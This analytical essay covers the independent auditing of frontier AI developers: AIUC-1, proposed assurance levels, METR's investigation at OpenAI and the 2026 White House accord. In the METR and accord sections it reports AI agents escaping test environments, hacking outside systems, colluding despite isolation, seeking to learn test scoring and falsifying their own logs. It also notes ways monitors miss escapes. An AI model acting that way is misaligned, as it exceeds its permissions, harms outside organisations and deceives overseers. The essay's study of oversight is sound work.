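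F002, the requirement on catastrophic misuse, is the part of AIUC-1 that most directly concerns the model's developer. The main evidence it calls for is the developer's own results from tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. In the earlier example, the developer's chief executive kept the memo about biological weapons from the board. The shop's vendor would ask that developer for test results and could file whatever it received as evidence. People outside the developer might never learn of the researchers' warning that they did not know how to test for this reliably.

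Requests like this still put some pressure on developers. If hundreds of vendors need test results before they can certify their agents, a developer that has none will lose sales. A vendor's checks on its model suppliers add similar pressure, although AIUC's criteria for those checks cover data handling, security and compliance, not how the supplier decides what to train. Developers face all of this pressure when they want to sell a model, after they have trained it.

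The AI Controls Matrix also applies to companies that provide models, and it has a domain on model security. A developer that followed it would protect its training systems from tampering and document the result, but it could do both well for a model that it should not have trained.

A frontier developer could also have AIUC certify an agent that only its own staff use, as KPMG did. That would cover internal use of a new model, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certification leaves out if its scope is limited to customer products. The auditor would examine the agent's logs, permissions and limits, and AIUC would try to make the agent exceed those permissions and limits. However, the developer would have to volunteer the agent and could choose an older, safer one.

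## Proposals for auditing frontier AI developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the developer, including its unreleased models and the people who decide what to do with them. A developer that only has to submit one well-behaved agent for certification can keep the auditor from examining the model it is training next.

The paper appeared in January 2026 alongside a new organisation to promote its ideas, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced AVERI on 15 January. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes a think tank that will write more detailed standards, build tools and run some pilot audits with companies. AVERI does not plan to become a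 large audit firm.

AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Brundage also lists AIUC as a donor. AIUC would gain from more demand for audits, but no single donor provides most of AVERI's money.

### What counts as an audit

Under the paper's definition, an auditor checks whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must come from outside the company and have deep access to non-public information. A developer counts as "frontier" if its general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best available.

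Checking whether a developer's claims are true would not be enough, because a true claim can be worthless. Brundage and colleagues give the example "we thought about safety before deploying this system". They concede that no sufficiently detailed, generally accepted criteria exist yet, and that existing laws mostly require developers to have some kind of safety policy. Until better criteria exist, auditors will often have to use the company's own policy, which is also the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001.

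The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or work on biological weapons; AI that behaves in ways nobody intended; theft or sabotage of models and data; and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. The paper compares this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and finds that it covers all of them, apart from minor harms and incidents that did not involve frontier AI. The audits leave out broader changes, such as the loss of skills across society, because they are meant for risks that can be traced to what one company did or failed to do.

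### Why the company as well as the model

An auditor can test a developer's main chatbot thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still miss risks. The developer's own staff may be using a more capable model with fewer restrictions, or the developer may loosen the chatbot's filters the following week. The chatbot may refuse a dangerous request but carry it out in harmless-looking pieces when a customer builds it into an agent. Even if the public website is secure, the servers that store the model's weights may not be, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

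An auditor can assess one part of an AI developer correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the developer as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". To avoid such errors, auditors would examine a developer's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together.

To assess governance, auditors would establish who decides to train or release a model, who is responsible in an emergency, and who writes the documents that the auditors read. If the chief executive has already announced a launch date, whoever has to finish the risk assessment before then is under pressure, and an auditor who knows this will read the assessment more sceptically. Evidence could include board minutes, approval emails, records of concerns that staff raised with their superiors, and interviews with directors and executives. Auditors might also sit in on meetings and talk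 informally to employees, who may mention a habit of cutting corners that would not appear in policy documents.

Hardware records can also be evidence about governance. If a developer cannot explain how it used a large share of its chips in a given month, either it keeps poor records or it has trained a model it did not disclose.

The proposed audits are much closer to the decisions that matter than SOC 2, which is limited to commitments to customers. But the proposal separates setting standards from auditing, so it does not settle how many independent directors a developer needs or whether those directors must be able to stop a release.

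Practice in January 2026 fell far short of this. According to the paper, there was no known outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and the deepest known access had included one staff interview. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest of the paper's four levels.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

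The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how well the company performs. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The authors describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | Deception the auditor could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, with its safeguards on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Almost none, since the auditor relies heavily on the company's word |
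| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Cherry-picked test results, but not sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including model weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
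| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and surprise inspections | Nearly all, even by a rich company determined to cheat |

AAL-2 corresponds to what accountants call reasonable assurance. An AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

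The rules on independence become stricter at each level. At AAL-1, auditors disclose their conflicts of interest. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer has to pay. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement and is meant for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China in which neither side trusts the other.

When the paper appeared, AAL-4 audits were impossible and AAL-3 audits looked very difficult at best. The paper gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if significant investment began soon. These dates seem optimistic, since AAL-4 depends on hardware checks and cryptographic tools that are not yet practical at this scale.

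### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer that released 12 models last year claims that "we do not release a model before our safety review is complete".

At AAL-1, the auditor studies the newest model. The auditor reads the release policy, looks at the finished review and gets a signed statement from the head of safety that the review came before the launch. A reader can conclude that the policy exists and that nothing obviously contradicts the head of safety's statement about this model. If the head of safety finished the review two days after the launch and backdated it, the auditor would probably not find out.

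At AAL-2, the auditor compares the release checklist and the record of the decision with the time of the launch. The auditor also interviews both engineers and managers, repeats some of the tests, and confirms that customers are using the model that was reviewed. A sample conclusion for this level is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is almost exactly the claim. An AAL-2 audit should catch a developer that rushed a launch with two tests unfinished.

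However, that conclusion covers only the releases the auditor examined. If the developer rushed one of its 12 releases and the auditor examined four at random, the auditor had a two-in-three chance of missing it. The auditor could also fail to detect falsified records if several managers agreed to falsify them.

At AAL-3, the auditor follows every release as it happens and can read internal messages about safety. A message telling reviewers to sign now and finish the tests later would be hard to hide. The auditor would also know about models the developer gave only to a favoured partner. A reader could conclude that the claim held for all 12 releases unless the developer had taken extraordinary measures, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring tools.

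At AAL-4, several audit teams, independent of one another, compare the review dates with tamper-evident logs and hardware records. The developer would have to defeat all of these checks to release a model early in secret, so even a reader who assumed that it would cheat at every opportunity could rely on the result.

But a weak claim is still weak at AAL-4. A claim that models are reviewed before release would be true even if "release" did not include use by the developer's own staff, or if the review found a serious danger and the chief executive released the model anyway. An auditor who judged the developer against good outside standards could object to both, which is another reason the lack of such standards matters.

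Spending more on higher levels greatly improves the evidence on dates, model versions and computing power, but does much less to establish whether the reviewers understood what they signed.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

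The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The investigators also found falsified entries in about 7% of the agents' records they examined. The falsifications were all small, but auditors of AI agents evidently cannot assume that computer logs are authentic.

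The investigators had unusually good access in some respects. They read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 records, read more than 70,000 of the messages and files the agents had exchanged, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they had to request data from OpenAI because they could not search its systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too.

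OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records it had selected. After METR pointed out how incomplete these were, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it a much larger set. The investigators then randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and tried to find the record of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. A good auditor checks a client's list in the same way, but the investigators could do so only because OpenAI agreed to the extra visits.

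METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. It had the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. METR could say whether it thought the removals mattered, and it stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

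The researchers wrote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who takes no fee can therefore still have a reason to please the company, which is to be invited back. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that American investigators have after a plane crash.

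OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, nearly all about which models were involved and what the agents did and why. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repetition. The investigators also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, so their work was not an audit as Brundage and colleagues use the term, and it gave readers no basis for judging whether OpenAI's managers or directors had done their jobs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants full investigations to cover how training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months.

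### Too few qualified auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. If every frontier developer asked for the highest level of assurance now, there would be far too few auditors.

The authors reply that no single organisation needs all the skills an audit requires. A lead auditor, perhaps a large accounting firm, could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists in biology, computer security or AI testing. University researchers could do some of the technical work after extra training. The authors think auditors could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower levels this way.

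Finding enough independent auditors may be harder than finding enough skilled ones. Many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in a developer they audit, while allowing other team members to hold shares if they disclose them. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. To stay below 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients of equal size, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. The paper suggests a higher limit, or that audit firms also take on other kinds of work. It also calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the developer, such as an industry levy or payment by insurers.

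Rapid growth also risks lowering the quality of audits, as the SOC 2 market illustrates. In the launch post, Brundage worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines. The paper therefore recommends a body, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

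#### Who should count as qualified

The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers the whole British market for AI assurance. That market has 524 companies and about 12,500 workers, few of whom would be ready to audit a frontier developer. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no accredited body issues them, and buyers cannot easily judge their quality.

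The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared certifying individual auditors, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms, and chose to begin with individuals. Certifying a method too early could suggest a consensus that does not exist, and would make the method harder to change as the field develops. Few standards yet exist for accrediting firms. Even for individuals, the department thought it was too early to set up a regulated profession. It promised to form a consortium to work towards such a profession and to draw up a framework of the skills that auditors need.

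Research that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, did for the roadmap suggests that no single examination would be enough. People who audit governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while people who test models need deeper technical knowledge. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a basic qualification for everyone and additional ones for specialists, but they would also accredit firms.

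It makes sense to start by certifying individual auditors, since an auditor who does not understand AI is of little use under any scheme. But a certificate does not show that the auditor's firm gave them enough time, or would support them if they reported something the client disliked. SOC 2 auditors already need a licence, and some still produce identical reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) points out that a profession can also have codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. These would help if the bodies were willing to expel members.

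Better tools could help scarce experts do more. Kim and colleagues developed interview questions for everyone involved in an AI system, from its leaders to the people it affects, and a rubric for judging the answers. They tried this method on a company's document-labelling tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing support, and found problems specific to each. They also got feedback on the method from six experts. Both systems are far simpler than a frontier developer, but an auditor could use the same approach to ask engineers, managers and directors about one release and compare their accounts.

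### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors access. A model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, and an auditor who works for two competitors could carry ideas from one to the other, even unintentionally.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. In a merger, for example, a separate team may study confidential documents in an isolated "clean room" and take no part in commercial decisions. AI auditors could work at the developer's offices or on its laptops, and the developer could divide the most sensitive material among several auditors. The developer's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

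Technical solutions also exist, but they are less mature. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute on a way to test a model without showing the tests to the developer or the model's secrets to the tester. So far they have tried it only on small systems not in commercial use.

METR's experience supports the proposal on access, since OpenAI managed to show outsiders more than a thousand unredacted records within weeks of a serious incident. It is less encouraging about publication, because METR had to negotiate the wording with the company it was investigating. Under the proposal, disputes over redactions would go to an arbitrator. Six companies pledged in the White House accord to admit outside assessors, and those pledges will be much more useful if the assessors can publish what they find.

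### Systems that change faster than audits

A developer can change a model's instructions or filters in minutes, so an audit that takes three months may describe a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and propose checking different things on different schedules. Auditors would study governance and safety culture once or twice a year and review training runs, releases and serious incidents when they happen. Software would continuously monitor how deployed models behave.

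Each conclusion would also list the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would be downgraded automatically or marked for review. This would improve on a SOC 2 report, which covers only the past.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. The paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on this, and developers make far too many small changes for an auditor to review them all. If the threshold for review is too low, the conclusion will be under review most of the time and customers will learn to ignore the warnings. If it is too high, a developer could remove an important safeguard in several small steps without triggering a review.

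Conclusions about governance should stay valid longer than test results, because a company changes its release procedure less often than its models. But the procedure depends on people, and a developer could replace its head of safety the day after an audit ends. If the auditor wants the conclusion about the safety review to hold until the next visit, the auditor should do a new review whenever the head of safety leaves or there is any change to who can approve a release.

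## The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It says that each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have an outsider assess its safety controls and should choose a committee of independent directors to receive the results. The accord does not specify who should do the assessments, what access they should have or how often the assessments should take place, all of which Brundage and colleagues covered in a similar proposal in January.

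### How the accord came about

The agreement followed a run of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing frontier development. The same month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports.

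Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax". His officials also distrusted the groups best placed to review frontier models, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Many reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, the former AI czar under Trump, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". But congressional elections were five weeks away, and in a Quinnipiac University poll more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails.

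Six of the nearly two dozen executives at the White House lunch signed the accord: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder, and leaders of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir attended but did not sign. The lack of signatures from Microsoft and Amazon leaves a considerable gap, because both companies train models and sell access to other companies' models.

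Brockman is OpenAI's president. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was presenting new products that day. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Whether such warnings reach a board committee is a good test of the accord, because a committee that never heard about them could hardly oversee anything important.

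### What the signatories agreed to

The accord's main provision is a set of four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full.

| Layer | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they do what people intend) during training and deployment, and prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
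| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Board committee | Oversee and receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes any problems they find |

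The controls should cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They apply to training as well as deployment, so the accord covers more of the development process than a SOC 2 report on products that customers already use. But the company only has to monitor training runs. The accord has no rule about who may start one or what result should end it.

The accord leaves it unclear whether the companies promised to do any of this. It introduces the layers with the words "we believe each company should implement". Connor Martin, who used to help run the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objects in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should". The accord uses "will" only in the companies' promise to meet regularly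 to set standards and best practices.

Martin's criticism is a little too harsh, since the accord ends by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. In ordinary English that is a promise, and an executive who ignored it would be breaking their word. But a shareholder or customer who sued would have to persuade a court that the sentence made a promise, and then establish what the company had promised to do.

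### Comparison with the three lines model

Many large companies organise risk management using the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, last updated in 2020. The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks, such as a bank's loan officers. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who advise the first line, challenge it and monitor its risks, but normally report to management. The third line is internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and report to the board. The board can also hire outside auditors.

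In an AI company, the engineers who train a model and run its monitoring software would be in the first line. The accord's internal controls therefore fit the three-lines model well, as does its board committee. The accord also adds an outside assessor to the company's own three lines, which is useful when few people inside a company can risk annoying its leaders.

The internal checking team fits the three lines model less well because it combines the work of risk specialists and internal auditors. It has to establish whether the controls work and make sure the company fixes any that don't. If the team finds that a monitoring tool misses some of the agents' network traffic and helps the engineers redesign it, the team will be checking its own work when it tests the new tool six months later. A company following the model would normally keep its internal auditors out of the redesign to avoid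 this.

The signatories also did not specify who appoints the checking team or sets its pay. The board committee receives the team's reports, but the team's leader could still depend on the head of engineering for a promotion. The accord allows a company to follow the three lines model by splitting the team in two and letting the committee appoint the head of the auditing half, but it does not call for this.

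### What the text leaves open

#### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord does not set qualifications for auditors or define independence. The National Law Review points out that it also gives the government no role in choosing or approving auditors. A company could hire a large accounting firm where no one understands model training, or a small laboratory that understands it but has never done an audit.

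The phrase "auditor or evaluator" makes this choice more important, because the accord calls for an assessment of the company's controls, but evaluators normally test models. A test can provide evidence about the controls if, for example, the tester has an agent try to escape and checks whether an alarm goes off. A list of the model's scores on biology questions would not be enough.

Testing is also less reliable than the word "assessment" may suggest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). An auditor who relied on a handful of staged escapes would still need to consider how real escapes might differ.

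#### What "as intended" means

The accord has no criteria except the company's own intentions. Suppose a company designs a monitor to raise an alarm whenever an agent sends more than one gigabyte of data out of a test environment. An agent then steals a password, which takes up only a few bytes, and the monitor raises no alarm. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor worked as its designers intended.

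A SOC 2 auditor would also have to consider whether the control was well designed. The accord's auditor could do so, and a good one would, but a company that wanted to avoid the question could leave it out of the contract. The accord calls for "robust" controls, which gives an auditor some basis for objecting to a bad design, but it names no one to decide whether controls are robust.

#### What happens to a bad report

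The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the government. The accord also sets no deadlines for the first audit or later ones.

The committee's duty to "ensure any issues identified are remediated" is the most demanding part of the text. It could justify an order to stop a release until engineers have fixed a dangerous fault. But the signatories gave the committee no specific powers and did not define "remediated". A company might replace a faulty monitor, or it might record that the chief executive has accepted the risk and mark the issue as closed.

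Under the accord, each company should "designate" a committee, so it can use an existing one, such as its audit committee. It is unclear whether a developer owned by a larger company should use a committee of its own board or its parent's. Google's parent is Alphabet, and xAI's is SpaceX, whose directors also oversee a rocket business. A committee at the parent company would have more authority over the developer's managers but less time for AI.

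### Two companies that both comply

Northmoor and Pell are fictional developers that each train a large model and run thousands of AI agents in test environments. Both follow the accord.

| | Northmoor | Pell |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Continuous monitoring of every training run and agent, including models that only staff use | Continuous monitoring of agents' traffic to Pell's own servers, and a monthly test of each model in training |
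| Internal checking team | 30 people whose leader the board committee appoints | Two people who report to the head of product |
| External auditor | A year's work, with access to raw records and staff; the auditor chooses the tests | Five days' work on 25 alerts from the monitoring software |
| Board committee | Three directors with an adviser on AI; no release while a serious finding remains open | The existing accounts committee, which gets two pages twice a year |
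| Publication | A summary that the auditor has approved | A sentence on the website |

During the year, Northmoor's auditor stages 50 harmless escape attempts without warning the engineers. The monitoring software misses nine of them. The committee takes all the agents offline until the engineers have fixed the software and the auditor has repeated the tests.

Pell's auditor has never worked for Pell before and owns no shares in it. The auditor picks 25 alerts at random and finds that staff answered each one within 24 hours, as Pell's policy requires. The auditor concludes that the monitoring is operating as intended, and Pell repeats this on its website.

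However, every alert in that sample comes from an attempt the monitor caught. If agents made 100 attempts to escape and the monitor missed 90 of them, the auditor could examine all ten alerts and still report a perfect result. The auditor has to create some attempts or look for missed ones in other records, as Northmoor's auditor did.

A critic could reasonably say that Pell's controls are not robust, but Pell could reply that the accord doesn't define "robust" and that an independent auditor found no failures. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of the audit firm Schellman similarly says that two developers could meet the same commitment with vastly different levels of rigour. Schellman sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Pell would be free to choose a cheaper, less thorough auditor instead.

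Publication without common criteria could make matters worse. A customer who compared the two companies' statements would read that Northmoor's monitor missed nine escapes and that Pell's auditor found no problems. Northmoor would look like the more dangerous supplier, although it knows more about its weaknesses and has begun to repair them. If enough customers thought so, next year Northmoor would have a good reason to commission an audit like Pell's.

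### How to pay outside assessors

The signatories did not say who should pay for the assessments, so each company will probably pay its own assessor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new state laws on AI evaluators, warned about this conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

Fees are only part of the problem. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that many assessors are small and that some of their staff may come from AI companies. Former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time, so they may lose money if they publish a damaging report about their old employer. Others may hope to work for the company they are assessing.

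Koivula and Tlaie suggest Germany's TÜV inspection associations as a model. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An inspector who works for an association has less to fear from one angry factory owner than an inspector the owner hired directly.

The six signatories could use the accord's regular meetings to set up a similar fund. If they contributed equally, each would provide about 17% of the money, slightly above the share of fees from one client at which financial auditors often start to worry. That would still be much better than having the audited company pay the whole fee. Letting the fund choose the auditor would matter more, because no developer could then pick a lenient auditor or dismiss one for finding problems.

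A shared fund would not remove every conflict of interest. All six companies might prefer inspections that are cheap and draw little attention, and together they would have more influence over the fund than any one of them alone. Money from insurers, customers or a public levy would reduce that influence, and so would giving outsiders seats on the body that chooses the auditors.

### Progress by December 2026

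On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, representatives of all six companies met members of the administration's AI task force and set the first dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then and review compliance with the accord.

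These dates are an improvement on a text that had none, but their order is odd because companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for controls are due. An auditor who signs a contract in December may have to agree to its scope without knowing what the company's controls are supposed to achieve. The contract should therefore let the auditor expand the work in February, but a company in a hurry may not offer such a clause.

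The committee may also have little to read at its first meeting. Even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would take at least a few weeks. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December and its directors meet on 31 January, the directors can review a plan and perhaps some early findings, but they cannot reasonably conclude that the controls have worked over time.

The administration also said in September that the auditor would assess controls, but by December it said the auditor would "monitor model safety". A company might meet the December wording by hiring a laboratory to test its models, without having anyone from outside examine the checking team or the alarms. To satisfy both descriptions, the auditor would have to test the models and use the results to judge the controls.

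None of the six companies appears to have named its auditor under the accord, described the auditor's access or announced the members of its committee by early December. They did not all start from the same place:

- Anthropic had committed to independent evaluators before the accord, and METR had already reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by its models.
- OpenAI had made a similar commitment and had let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident on its premises.
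- Google had reportedly been in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about safety before it signed, but it has not announced an assessor under the accord.
- Meta had disclosed a testing incident. Its chief executive welcomed the accord's audits and reviews but did not say who would carry them out.
- Nvidia mainly makes chips, so it would help to know which of its models it considers frontier models.
- For xAI, the administration's December list names SpaceX instead, which suggests that the committee will come from SpaceX's board. The companies have not confirmed this.

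NPR reports that Anthropic and OpenAI said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators even before they signed. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes earlier commitments by key AI companies to give outside evaluators access to their operations. Crediting the accord with every assessment these companies announce in 2027 would therefore overstate its effect. A fairer test is whether Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do things they had not already planned, and whether Anthropic and OpenAI give assessors new rights.

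Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The AI task force could do some of this work, but its December timetable includes no penalty for a company that misses a date.

### The case for the accord

The most important argument for the accord is that rivals made the commitment together. A developer that delays a model after a bad audit may lose customers to a competitor without an auditor. If all developers have auditors and take the findings seriously, each loses less by being cautious. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to controls and several layers of review, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point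 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

This argument depends on whether the companies can see what their competitors do. Northmoor would gain little confidence from Pell's promise if it suspected that Pell's audit lasted five days. The regular meetings could help by letting the companies agree on minimum tests and exchange evidence that they had carried them out. Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Trump's signature could plausibly be read as a signal that antitrust officials will tolerate such cooperation. Such a signal would not exempt the companies from antitrust law, however, and cautious lawyers may still tell them to share very little.

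Some supporters value the accord because it avoids regulation. In Gingrich 360's *The Golden Age of Super Intelligence*, former House speaker Newt Gingrich argues that a burdensome new bureaucracy would hamper American companies or drive them abroad. That objection is serious for a licensing system that delays every model by months, but weaker for a basic audit requirement, since the cheapest audits Brundage and colleagues propose would cost companies of this size a tiny part of their budgets. A law could also apply to any company that sells frontier models in the United States, wherever it trains them.

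The National Law Review argues almost the opposite, that the accord may be most useful as a draft for regulation. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps". A law that requires working controls, independent tests and board oversight may age better than one that prescribes how to build a model. Companies that have publicly praised the four layers would also find it awkward to tell Congress that those layers are impossible.

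According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord could delay legislation if Congress agrees with Sacks, but a law could still follow if Congress shares Amodei's view. The outcome is still uncertain, though a visible failure by one of the signatories would probably make legislation more likely.

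### The case against the accord

Critics mainly object that a company loses nothing by ignoring the accord. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that self-regulation will need support from binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, was more positive and thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

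Martin judges the accord by the three legal requirements for an agreement with his former committee, which must be effective, verifiable, and both monitorable and enforceable. The accord does best on verification, since anyone could check whether a company has named an auditor or a committee if it publishes the names, but outsiders cannot check how good the audit was. Nobody has the power to enforce the accord, so its effectiveness depends on what the companies already want to do.

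AI companies may not want to do very much about safety. Martin cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company losing money at that rate needs new revenue quickly, even if its leaders want to be careful. Martin argues that a company has a business reason to move money from capability to safety only when the extra safety work would pay off at least as well.

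Two weeks before the signing, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The paper warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Checking for these three failures is a good way to test the accord.

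The accord covers mechanisms of risk fairly well because it addresses models that hack other systems, but an auditor of software controls may never learn that executives ignored a warning. It lists cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical threats as harms but omits emotional dependence and discrimination, though the phrase "areas like" lets a company include them if it wants to. The third test is the most worrying because, after an accident, Pell could show a court or a customer its favourable audit without disclosing the five-day contract.

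The Center for Democracy and Technology also recognises that better rules for auditors would not solve the scientific problem. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Because even an honest, well-paid auditor can be wrong about a model, a good contract would require the auditor to report what they could not test, so that directors do not take missing evidence as a sign of safety.

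Publication could give the accord some force even without fines. Suppose Northmoor's committee learns of a serious fault, and the six-week delay to fix it would cost $600 million. If the company released the model anyway and customers found out, it would lose $2 billion in sales. If the report were confidential and had a 10% chance of leaking, the expected loss would be $200 million, so a company that cared only about money would release the model. If the auditor had the right to publish the finding immediately, the same company would fix the fault first.

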